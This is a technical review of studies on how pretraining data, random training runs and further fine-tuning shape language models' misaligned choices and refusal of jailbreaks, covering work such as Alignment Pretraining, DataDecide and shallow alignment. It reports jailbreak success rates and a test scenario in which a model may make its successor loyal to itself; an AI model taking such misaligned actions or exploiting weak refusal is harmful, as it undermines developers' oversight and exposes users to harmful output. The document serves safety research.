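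They compared four versions. The Unfiltered model came from a checkpoint trained for *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering out hazardous knowledge, and its pretraining data contained the usual amount of discussion of AI. For the Filtered model, they removed the documents that a blocklist flagged as about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AI systems facing difficult decisions, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

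All four were then trained on the SFT and DPO data of Olmo 3 Instruct, but without RL. This recipe is much more realistic than those in the smaller studies.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two actions to choose from. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action. It measures which choice a model says an AI would make, not whether the model refuses harmful requests or withstands jailbreaks, so these results can't be converted into differences in ASR.

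The first three columns below are for questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents. The last column is for new questions from a textbook.

| Pretraining data | Base model | Post-trained, "AI assistant" prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt | Base model, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
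| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% | 40.1% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% | 5.9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 9%. The effect was nearly as large on new questions, so the model had not just memorized the right answers to particular scenarios.

After post-training, 61% to 81% of the gap remained between the Unfiltered model and the one whose pretraining data included well-behaved AI. The gap fell from 35.5 points to between 21.7 and 28.6 points, depending on the system prompt. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted through further training on harmless tasks.

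This looks like much stronger evidence for pretraining than the safety-label experiment gave, but the comparison was uneven. The synthetic documents dealt with the same kind of decision as the test, while the safety examples in Olmo 3's post-training data are about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so little in them was likely to change the answers. A fairer experiment would add the same number of documents about well-behaved AI to post-training instead and compare the results.

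The Unfiltered model may also be less misaligned than its score suggests. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, since the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. The Unfiltered model favored options by position more strongly than any other model they trained or used. Some of its 45% may reflect confusion about the format, and some of the improvement in the other models may come from understanding the questions better.

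These results give mixed support to the idea that a model needs to see bad behaviour to avoid it. After post-training, the model with extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the Unfiltered one, matching the pattern in the 4chan experiment. But the Filtered model also did better than the Unfiltered one, both before and after post-training, so removing the material helped too.

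The results also depended on when the researchers added the documents. When they added documents about badly behaved AI only in a final billion tokens of pretraining, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 47.5% of the time under the "AI assistant" prompt, compared with 26.8% when such documents ran through the whole of pretraining. For documents about well-behaved AI, adding them late worked almost as well as including them throughout (14.4% misaligned choices against 12.4%) and needed about a tenth of the synthetic text. The researchers have no clear explanation for the reversal. They trained each version once, and the error bars cover only differences in prompt wording.

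### From experiments to released families

All five studies changed the corpus deliberately, and most of the changes were strong. Developers are unlikely to fill a tenth of a corpus with 4chan posts or insert a safety label after every hundred words. The developers of Olmo, Gemma and Apertus all filter out some kinds of harmful text, so their corpora may differ much less than those in the experiments. Even large differences sometimes had little effect on the finished model. In the 4chan study, toxicity after SFT varied by less than 2 points as the toxic share rose from 0% to 20%.

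Small additions of well-chosen text are more realistic. The documents about well-behaved AI made up 1% of the data, close to the share of assistant-style text in Olmo 3's midtraining. Lu and colleagues changed an even shorter final part of pretraining and found that this changed DPO's effect on refusal. If a developer's pretraining data affect safety, a deliberate addition like this late in pretraining is a more likely cause than the general cleanliness of its web pages.

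Commercial corpora also differ in ways that none of these experiments varied. For example, the experiments used models pretrained mainly or only on English, so the results do little to explain why Olmo 3.1 32B complied with so many more translated requests than Qwen3.5 27B. To test whether pretraining languages contribute to that gap, someone would have to pretrain models with and without text in other languages, then post-train them on the same English refusals.

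Scale is another obstacle. The experimental models were trained on at most about 600 billion tokens, compared with about 6 trillion for Olmo 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Their post-training was also short, and none of it included RL, the stage where the OLMo 2 models diverged.

*Alignment Pretraining* unintentionally shows how much these other factors can matter. Tice and colleagues also tested the released Olmo 3 7B on the same questions, and it chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time under the "AI assistant" prompt. Their Unfiltered model, which had nearly the same SFT and DPO data, did so 41.0% of the time. Olmo 3 had about eleven times as much pretraining, instruction data in midtraining, an extra round of SFT on reasoning, and RL. One or more of these differences seems to have lowered the misalignment rate almost as much as adding documents about well-behaved AI did.

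Before using any of these studies to explain a gap, an investigator should check how much the two corpora differ in the relevant respect. The pretraining data for Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 are public, so the harm classifier that Maini and colleagues released could measure the share of harmful text in each. If both corpora contained, say, 2% to 3% harmful text, the experiments would give little reason to blame that text for a 20-point gap. If the shares were very different, the next step would be to train two small models on samples of the real corpora, with the same tokenizer, token count and post-training, and see whether a gap in the same direction appeared.

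## Separating the data from the chance of one training run

Most of those studies trained a model only once on each version of a corpus, so chance could explain some of the differences they found. Separating chance from the effect of the data takes several runs on each of several corpora, which few safety researchers can afford. Chang and colleagues avoided most of the cost by starting from runs that the Allen Institute had already released.

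### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 data recipes, with 100 billion tokens per run. The recipes start from public collections such as C4, Dolma and DCLM, and differ in sources, deduplication, mixing and quality filters. For example, one leaves Reddit out of Dolma, and another keeps only the 3% of DCLM that a classifier rates as most educational. They ran each recipe three times, changing only the random seed, which sets both the starting parameters and the order of the data.

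Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training. This was SFT on the Tülu 3 mixture, about 13% of which is safety data, followed by DPO, with no RL. They post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the training examples, for a total of 150 models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The prompts came from WildJailbreak and HarmBench, and the researchers removed any that overlapped with the post-training data. The WildGuard judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model that refused 7 times out of 20 has a non-refusal rate of 65% on that prompt. The non-refusal rate is not quite an ASR, because it also counts harmless answers that aren't refusals.

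### Correcting a correlation for sampling noise

Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between two models' 3,212 non-refusal rates to see whether the models fail on the same prompts. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so even a model and its exact copy would correlate at less than 1. To estimate how much less, the researchers split each model's answers into odd- and even-numbered ones and correlated the rates from the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of 20 answers is:

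ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

They then divided the measured correlation r between models a and b by the highest value that noise would allow:

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ × ρᵦ)

For twelve models trained on one data recipe, the reliability was about 0.945. Dividing the measured correlations by this reliability raises them from 0.930 to 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, and from 0.767 to 0.81 for models from different runs.

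The correction passed a check in which the researchers post-trained the same twelve models again with the same data and seeds, changing only how they divided the work among GPUs. The corrected correlation between the original models and the repeats was 0.9999.

### Two results that seem to conflict

These are the averages over all 25 data recipes:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
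|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, models that shared a run were the most alike. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data, at least among these corpora.

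The result is different for how often jailbreaks work overall. Here Chang and colleagues took each model's average non-refusal rate and divided the variance among three sources:

| Source | Standard deviation | Share of variance | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3.5 points | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 points | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Order of post-training examples | 2.1 points | 19% | 11% to 37% |

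The shares include a correction for the judge's errors, which changes them by no more than 2 percentage points.

An invented example with four prompts shows how both results can be true. The table gives non-refusal rates for two runs on each of two data recipes.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, run 1 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Recipe A, run 2 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
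| Recipe B, run 1 | 20% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Recipe B, run 2 | 25% | 65% | 55% | 95% | 60% |

The data recipe explains all the variance in the averages, and the run explains none. But two runs on the same recipe correlate at only 0.82, not much more than the 0.72 for runs on different recipes. Each run makes some prompts more effective and others less, and these changes cancel out in the average. Recipe B makes the prompts more effective on the whole, but a correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level.

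### How firm are the shares?

The data recipe's 49% share of the variance depends heavily on one unusual corpus. Models trained on the most educational 3% of DCLM had an average non-refusal rate of 66.4%, while the other 24 recipes ranged from 46.4% to 57.6%. Without that corpus, the data recipe's share would fall to about 28%, below the training run's share of about 45%, based on the published averages and assuming the other two sources of variance stay the same.

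The results also depend on the choice of judge and prompts. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the data recipe accounted for 23% of the variance and the training run for 49%. With WildGuard on plain harmful requests, the shares were 62% and 29%. On harmless prompts, they were 12% and 72%, so chance differences between runs mattered most for over-refusal.

Chang and colleagues post-trained three base models, each from a separate training run on the same data recipe, four times each. The four assistants from one run answered 22% to 25% of plain harmful requests and refused 36% to 43% of harmless prompts. The eight assistants from the other two runs answered 27% to 30% of the harmful requests and refused 26% to 33% of the harmless prompts. The data and safety training were the same, so the first run produced a stricter model by chance. If these runs belonged to different companies, an observer might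 easily attribute the difference to the companies' attitudes to safety.

Chance also affects which attack looks strongest. The HarmBench prompts use 91 jailbreak templates. The most successful template stayed the same in 67% of cases when the post-training was repeated, but in only 27% when the model was pretrained again on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, a new run reversed their order about a quarter of the time. If one family seems especially weak against a certain kind of jailbreak, that weakness may therefore be specific to a single pretraining run.

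### Running the same seed again

The seed appears to explain only a small part of why separate pretraining runs produce models with different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the starting parameters and the order of the data were identical. Models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds and 0.985 for models that share a run.

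GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. After one training step, the parameters of two runs with the same seed already differed by a few parts per million. By the end of training, each same-seed repeat was about 94% as far from the original run as a run with a different seed was.

The researchers also trained one model that shared only its starting parameters with the original run and another that shared only the order of the data. Neither kind of sharing detectably raised the correlation. A developer therefore can't recover a model's particular weaknesses or strengths from a saved seed, only from the trained model itself.

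Much of the difference between runs is in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, although the researchers tested this on only one data recipe. For each prompt, they changed how strongly one model's activations pointed along its own refusal direction, to match the strength in a model from another run. Changing this one number per prompt moved the correlation between the two models about halfway to the level for models that share a run. Assigning the numbers to the wrong prompts moved the models further apart.

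### What the judge got wrong

According to WildGuard, the 150 models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average. Two of the researchers checked this by labelling 400 answers without seeing WildGuard's labels. WildGuard had flagged nearly all of the real non-refusals, but only about half of the answers it flagged were non-refusals. Correcting for these errors lowered the average to 27.8%, with a 95% interval from 23.0% to 32.4%.

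The correction is more reliable for the average than for gaps between models. Chang and colleagues multiplied the rates by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed, which shrinks every gap by about half. But if the judge wrongly flags a fixed share of refusals, about 37% in this audit, the true gaps are about 1.6 times as large as measured, according to the earlier formula for judge errors. The audit had only about 16 answers per data recipe, too few to show which assumption is better.

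The judge's mistakes could also have inflated the agreement between models from the same run, because these models write similar answers, which the judge might misread in the same way. The researchers therefore labelled another 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With these labels, models from the same run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. These figures are lower because they rest on three answers per prompt and have no noise correction, but the difference between them remained clear.

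### Changing the safety data

The 19% reflects only the order of the training examples, so these shares don't compare pretraining data with post-training recipes. The study's best evidence on that comparison comes from a smaller experiment.

Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the SFT data with an equal number from other public datasets, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same. They then repeated post-training on the three base models from one data recipe, with everything else unchanged. Models from the same run still agreed much more closely than models from different runs (0.966 versus 0.788).

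The researchers had predicted a correlation above 0.811, but when they compared models across the two safety datasets, even models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558. Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than changing the pretraining run did. Nearly all of the safety data's effect was on the WildJailbreak prompts, probably because the original safety data included WildJailbreak training examples and the replacement didn't.

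The average non-refusal rate also fell, from 49% to 25% by the judge's labels, which is more than the 20-point difference between the best and worst of the 25 corpora. The human audits suggest a smaller fall, from about 30% to 19%, because the judge wrongly labeled fewer responses as non-refusals with the new data. That is still about as large as the corrected 10-point difference between the best and worst corpora.

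Across this recipe and two related ones, the new safety data lowered the judge's rate by an average of 18 points. If half of the 150 models had received the new data and it had lowered all their rates by that amount, the safety data would add a variance of (18 / 2)² = 81 squared points, compared with about 24 from the other three sources together. By this rough calculation, pretraining data's share of the variance would drop from about half to 12%.

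### How large a gap can chance produce?

An investigator who compares two data recipes usually has one model of each. In Chang and colleagues' data, such a comparison put the two recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. The error rate was 45%, little better than guessing, for recipes less than 1 point apart, and below 1% for recipes at least 8 points apart.

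The standard error (SE) of a recipe's average depends on the number of pretraining runs, n, and the number of times the investigator post-trains each one, m:

SE² = 2.7² / n + 2.1² / (n × m)

The last column of the table gives 1.96 × √2 × SE, the gap between two recipes that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time.

| Models for each recipe | Standard error | Gap that chance rarely exceeds |
|---|---|---|
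| 1 run, post-trained once | 3.44 points | 9.5 points |
| 1 run, post-trained 4 times | 2.93 points | 8.1 points |
| 2 runs, each post-trained once | 2.43 points | 6.7 points |
| 3 runs, each post-trained once | 1.99 points | 5.5 points |
| 12 runs, each post-trained once | about 1 point | 2.8 points |

Repeating the post-training takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 745 for a pretraining run. But repeating it on a single pretraining run cannot bring the standard error below 2.7 points, no matter how many repeats are done.

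The table also helps interpret results for individual corpora. Leaving the instruction collection Flan out of Dolma lowered the average non-refusal rate from 54.5% to 50.8%. With six models per recipe (three runs, each post-trained twice), the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 3.7-point drop could be chance.

When comparing two families with one run each, a gap must exceed 9.5 points to rule out chance, assuming their chance variation is like that of these small models. The 53-point gap between Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on disguised prompts is far too large to be due to chance. The 5-point gap between openPangu 7B and Qwen3 8B, with attack text in the prompt, could easily be due to chance.

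Odds give a fairer threshold than percentage points when rates are close to zero. At the average rate in this study, a 9.5-point increase multiplies the odds of a non-refusal by about 1.5. If chance acts on the odds in the same way at lower rates, rates of 5% and 7.2% would differ by just the threshold amount. The gap between openPangu and Qwen3 is slightly above the threshold on this scale, with odds that differ by a factor of 1.6. The translated gap between Qwen3.5 27B (0.4%) and Olmo 3.1 32B (13.7%) is far above it on either scale.

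### Applying the figures to larger models

These thresholds assume that chance affects a large commercial model about as much as a 1-billion-parameter model. The evidence for this is indirect. Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison of runs with models of 150 and 300 million parameters. They had predicted that as models got larger, the training run would have steadily less effect on which jailbreaks work. Sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The effect was smallest at 1 billion, but the trend is not clear enough to extend to models 30 times larger.

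There is some evidence that general ability still varies between training runs at 7 billion parameters. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models of this size that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation between runs was below 1 point on nearly all their tests, and reached about 2 points on a test with only 100 questions.

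However, refusal rates can vary between runs even when ability scores are stable. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points for the average score on ten ability tests and 2.7 points for the non-refusal rate. A developer who tests only ability could therefore miss a noticeable difference in safety between two runs.

Chance variation from post-training may also be larger than these models suggest. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small assistants on harmless instructions with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Some of that range comes from random sampling of the answers. Chang and colleagues also left out RL, the stage in which the OLMo 2 models diverged,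 so their figures don't include the chance variation that RL adds.

The narrow range of pretraining data is another limitation. Ten of the 25 recipes are versions or mixtures of DCLM, and another twelve are based on Dolma or the Falcon web corpus. The recipes don't vary in the ways that may matter most between families, such as the amount of non-English text or of assistant-style text late in pretraining. Corpora that differ more would probably account for a larger share of the variance, as the unusual educational corpus suggests. The estimates of chance are easier to apply elsewhere than the 49% share because they don't depend on how different the corpora are.

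Pretraining a large model several times to measure the effect of chance directly is usually too expensive. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible substitute, which is to compare the last few checkpoints of a single run. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. When a test's scores varied more between these runs, they also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). An investigator could therefore post-train several late checkpoints of a model such as Olmo 3 and use the spread in their refusal rates as a rough guide to how much those rates would vary between pretraining runs.

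Heineman and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics and code, not safety. Late checkpoints share almost all of their training, so their refusal rates might be very similar even if those of separate runs differed. An investigator could test this at small scale with the DataDecide models, because Magnusson and colleagues released both intermediate checkpoints and repeated runs. If the spread between late checkpoints were, say, a third of the spread between runs, the investigator could multiply the checkpoint spread in a larger model by three to estimate its spread between runs.

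## What survives further training

Most of the comparisons so far consider models only as their developers released them, but refusal can weaken when users train a model further.

If an hour of training on school mathematics undoes a model's refusal behaviour, that shows only that the behaviour was weakly established, not that post-training added it. Suppose that one model learned to refuse in SFT and another from refusal dialogues in its pretraining corpus, and that mathematics training lowers both refusal rates from 95% to 60%. The 35-point drop would be the same for both models, so it could not be used to tell where either one learned to refuse.

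Maini and colleagues' experiment suggests that pretraining data can also change how much further training erodes refusal, even when post-training is the same. Attributing erosion to pretraining or post-training therefore requires the same controlled comparisons as attributing a gap in attack success rate.

### Refusal in the first few words

The best-known account of fragile refusal is shallow alignment, the idea that post-training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested this idea on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with 330 harmful requests. Llama 2's assistant version began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable".

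The researchers then gave the base models the start of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows how often their continuations were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model that has written half a refusal usually finishes it, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its responses begin.

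To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same requests and compared the assistant's predictions with the base model's, one token at a time:

difference at token k = KL(assistant's prediction ‖ base model's prediction), given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer

KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, was much higher between the assistant and its base model for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the assistant predicted the rest much as its base model would. Further fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of the early tokens most, which would explain why it can undo refusal so quickly.

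Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training allows this shortcut. SFT examples rarely include a response that starts to give a harmful answer and then refuses. In RL, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would write after one.

This result indicates that a model learns during pretraining how refusals continue and learns during post-training to start them. The experiments covered only two families, both now old, and were not designed to explain a gap between them.

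Depth also depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model differed from the base model at later tokens too, and it often resisted common attacks better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess the conversation and record a decision before answering, which spreads the change over the whole assessment. Released families also seem to vary in depth, since they differed widely in the Huawei study when the response began with misleading text.

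Later work suggests that when the new training data are harmless, their effect on refusal also depends on tokens after the first few in each answer. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared filters that remove harmless examples likely to weaken refusal. After training on 10,000 unfiltered examples, Qwen2.5 7B had an ASR of 51.5% on HarmBench. A filter based on only the first ten tokens of each answer didn't help, and the ASR was 54.5%. The paper's own filter, which used whole answers, lowered it to 12.5%. The two filters differ in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that later tokens matter.

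### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation, called elasticity, based on the relative sizes of the training sets.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability of p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text. A model with limited capacity can't compress everything perfectly, so it saves the most bits overall by fitting the largest dataset well.

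Now add a small third dataset, such as a user's fine-tuning data. The model fits both of the older datasets a little worse, but the smaller one suffers more. Up to a constant factor:

loss of fit on alignment data = k × loss of fit on pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. For Olmo 3 7B, with about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 49 billion of SFT, k is about 120. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring stretches further.

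The theorem is seriously limited as a description of real training because it treats all three datasets as if the model had learned them together, so its result depends on their sizes but not their order. It also assumes that each dataset follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the theory's main weakness.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" tests two predictions, the first of which, resistance, is that a model returns to its earlier behaviour more easily than it moves away from it. The researchers saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning each of three Llama base models, then trained checkpoints on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse, although in one case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Another possible explanation is that the later checkpoint had had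 more practice at that kind of answer.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more safety training loses its safety faster when trained in the opposite direction. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B behaved this way after a small amount of such training. The versions with the most safety training started safest, lost safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. Starting safer would explain why they had a larger drop, but not why they ended up below the others. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. The TinyLlama checkpoints came from one pretraining run, so they may also have differed in learning rate, as Springer and colleagues' Olmo checkpoints did.

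If elasticity explains the differences between families, Qwen3 8B should lose refusal more easily than Olmo 3 7B after the same amount of safety training, because its pretraining was much longer. A reasonable test would be to apply one SFT recipe to both base models and then the same benign fine-tuning, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

### The same harmless data on different families

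Zhang and colleagues gave three assistants the same fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers. The table gives their attack success rates (ASRs) on HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Model | Before | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 14.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 9.0% | 51.5% |

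Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on Alpaca caused no obvious drop in safety for Llama 3 and a severe one for Qwen2.5. The last column does show a smaller increase in ASR for Llama 3 (18 points) than for Qwen2.5 (45 points). But Llama 3's ASR still rose sixfold, and few people would consider the resulting model safe.

The middle column gives the opposite ranking. After training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, Llama 3's ASR rose by an average of 15 points over three draws, while Qwen2.5's rose by only 2.5. An investigator who looked only at these results would have tried to explain why Qwen was more robust. But Llama 3.1 ended up much closer to Qwen2.5 than to Llama 3, so the results don't show a general difference between the Llama and Qwen families.

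The gap nearly disappeared after training on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions. Llama 3's ASR reached 77.5% and Qwen2.5's reached 83.5%. But these figures need checking, because Qwen2.5's three published results for unfiltered Dolly are identical to Llama 3's results with one of the filters, which looks like a copying error.

Even a consistent difference would not identify the cause, since the three models differ in both pretraining and post-training. The same dataset may also change some models more than others. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama 3.2 1B. Training that model on its own answers reduced its safety far less than training it on the original ones, and the first pass with Dolly's questions made it slightly safer. A family could therefore look robust simply because Alpaca's answers resemble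 its own. Measuring how well each model predicts the answers before further training would help to detect this.

Chance also affects safety results, through both the random seed and variation between repeated tests of the same model. In Fraser and colleagues' study, results varied more across repeated tests of one fine-tuned model than across repeated tests of the original, so fine-tuning can both reduce a model's safety and make it harder to measure.

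### Reading safety against capability

Nobody fine-tunes a model on harmless data just to see what happens to its refusals. Users want it to get better at something, and they usually keep the checkpoint that does best. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, therefore argue for comparing models at that point. These are the shares of responses to 1,840 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 rated as harmful, at each model's most accurate checkpoint:

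| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Science problems with reasoning | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Multiple-choice science | 6.5% | 35.8% |

Both models became much better at mathematics and lost almost no safety. Accuracy rose from 46% to 68% for Llama and from 44% to 77% for Qwen. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had reached an attack success rate of 47.5% according to the same judge. The two experiments used different prompts, training settings and data, but the comparison shows that we can infer little about how fragile a model is from one fine-tuning experiment.

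Much of Qwen's 35.8% rate probably comes from Llama Guard mislabelling meaningless answers as unsafe. The Qwen models had learned from the multiple-choice data to answer with a single letter, and began answering harmful requests the same way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe for one checkpoint of the smaller Qwen3 4B. They recommend also measuring perplexity, which is high when text is incoherent, to catch such cases.

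Stopping training too early can also mislead. In these experiments, safety usually worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. Llama 3.2 1B was the main exception. Fraser and colleagues did not see this recovery, but Llama 3.2 1B was one of the two models they studied. The reason for the recovery is unknown.

The measured change in safety also depends on the test. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts from BeaverTails, another collection of harmful requests. To compare families fairly, researchers would train each model to the same level on a useful task, use several seeds and test sets, and measure safety throughout training instead of at a single point.

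### The last 500 million tokens

Comparing finished assistants can't show how much of the erosion is due to the base model and how much to post-training. Lu and colleagues could separate the two because they controlled both. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens and made six versions of it, continuing pretraining in each with 500 million tokens from a single source. The sources were web pages, differently filtered web pages, writing about norms and AI behaviour, mathematics, synthetic educational text, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

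All six versions then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for helpfulness. The researchers ran SFT and DPO three times with different seeds. The table gives the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests, excluding prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

| Last pretraining data | After SFT | After DPO | Erosion |
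|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 points |

After SFT, the web version refused slightly more often than the safety version, and the two were within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability. After DPO, the safety version was 6.9 points ahead on refusal. A developer who tested them only after SFT would reasonably conclude that the last part of pretraining had made no difference to refusal.

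The 8.2-point difference in erosion is the interaction described earlier. The safety text had no visible benefit after SFT and only changed how the model responded to DPO, so testing refusal before DPO could not detect the effect. DPO divided the odds of refusal by about 6.4 in the web version and 4.2 in the safety version, so the effect also appears when refusal is measured in odds instead of percentage points.

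The effect varied between tests. The safety version lost 3.3 points less than the web version on AdvBench, 5.2 points less on BeaverTails and 16.2 points less on the unsafe part of XSTest, so about two thirds of the average difference comes from XSTest.

Any extra pretraining seems to have helped a little. A version that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT lost 37.8 points in DPO, 5.6 more than the web version. Filtered web pages and mathematics gave no more protection than ordinary web pages. The writing about norms had little overall effect even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so copying those phrases probably doesn't explain the safety text's effect. The results for synthetic educational text are harder to interpret, because it protected refusal on some tests and, after DPO, that version's overall refusal rate did not differ significantly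 from the safety version's.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the safety text had to come last. They trained two versions on the same filtered web pages and the same safety text, in opposite orders. The erosion in DPO was:

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, then safety text | 2.6 points | 25.2 points | 34.8 points |
| Safety text, then web pages | 12.7 points | 44.2 points | 50.7 points |

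Putting the safety text last preserved 15 points of refusal on average. The amount of safety data was constant here, whereas Sam and colleagues' timing study varied both its amount and its position. The result is also hard to reconcile with the simple form of elasticity, in which only dataset sizes matter.

The researchers apparently ran the continued pretraining only once for most versions, so their three seeds don't show how much chance affected that step. Other results make chance a less likely explanation. A second safety version, which saw each document only once, eroded about as much on XSTest (35.3 points). Pythia 1B, a model from another family, lost 25.3 points after web pages and 10.5 after safety text, although its two versions were less evenly matched after SFT. With a smaller set of preference pairs from human voters, both versions lost less refusal, and the difference between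 them shrank to 2.3 points.

### How far the effect reaches

The benefit faded as the final window became a smaller share of pretraining. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later checkpoints, always with 500 million tokens. This time they included the overlapping prompts, so the first figure is 9.1 points instead of 8.2.

| Earlier pretraining | Final window as a share of it | Erosion that safety text prevented |
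|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The 3.0 points could be chance, since the standard deviation across seeds was 4.5. But the researchers saw a similar decline when they kept the first checkpoint and shortened the window. There was still a clear effect with 50 million tokens (0.1%), but almost none with 5 million (0.01%).

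This makes late safety text a less likely explanation for differences between large released models. The Tülu 3 text in Olmo 3's midtraining is 1.1 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the model's pretraining. If the pattern in the table held at that scale, this text would barely change how much the later stages weaken refusal. A developer would need tens of billions of tokens of safety text to reach 1% of pretraining. The text might still affect refusal in other ways, such as by teaching the base model to refuse before SFT.

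The safety version also kept more of its refusals of harmless requests. Its refusal rate on borderline prompts from OR-Bench fell 13.5 points less than the web version's. Its average on four tests of general ability was 0.9 points lower. When Lu and colleagues used a classifier to rate how harmful the answers were, instead of counting refusals, they found at most a weak difference between the two versions. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, not the ability to tell which requests should be refused. In Pythia, however, over-refusal was the same in both versions.

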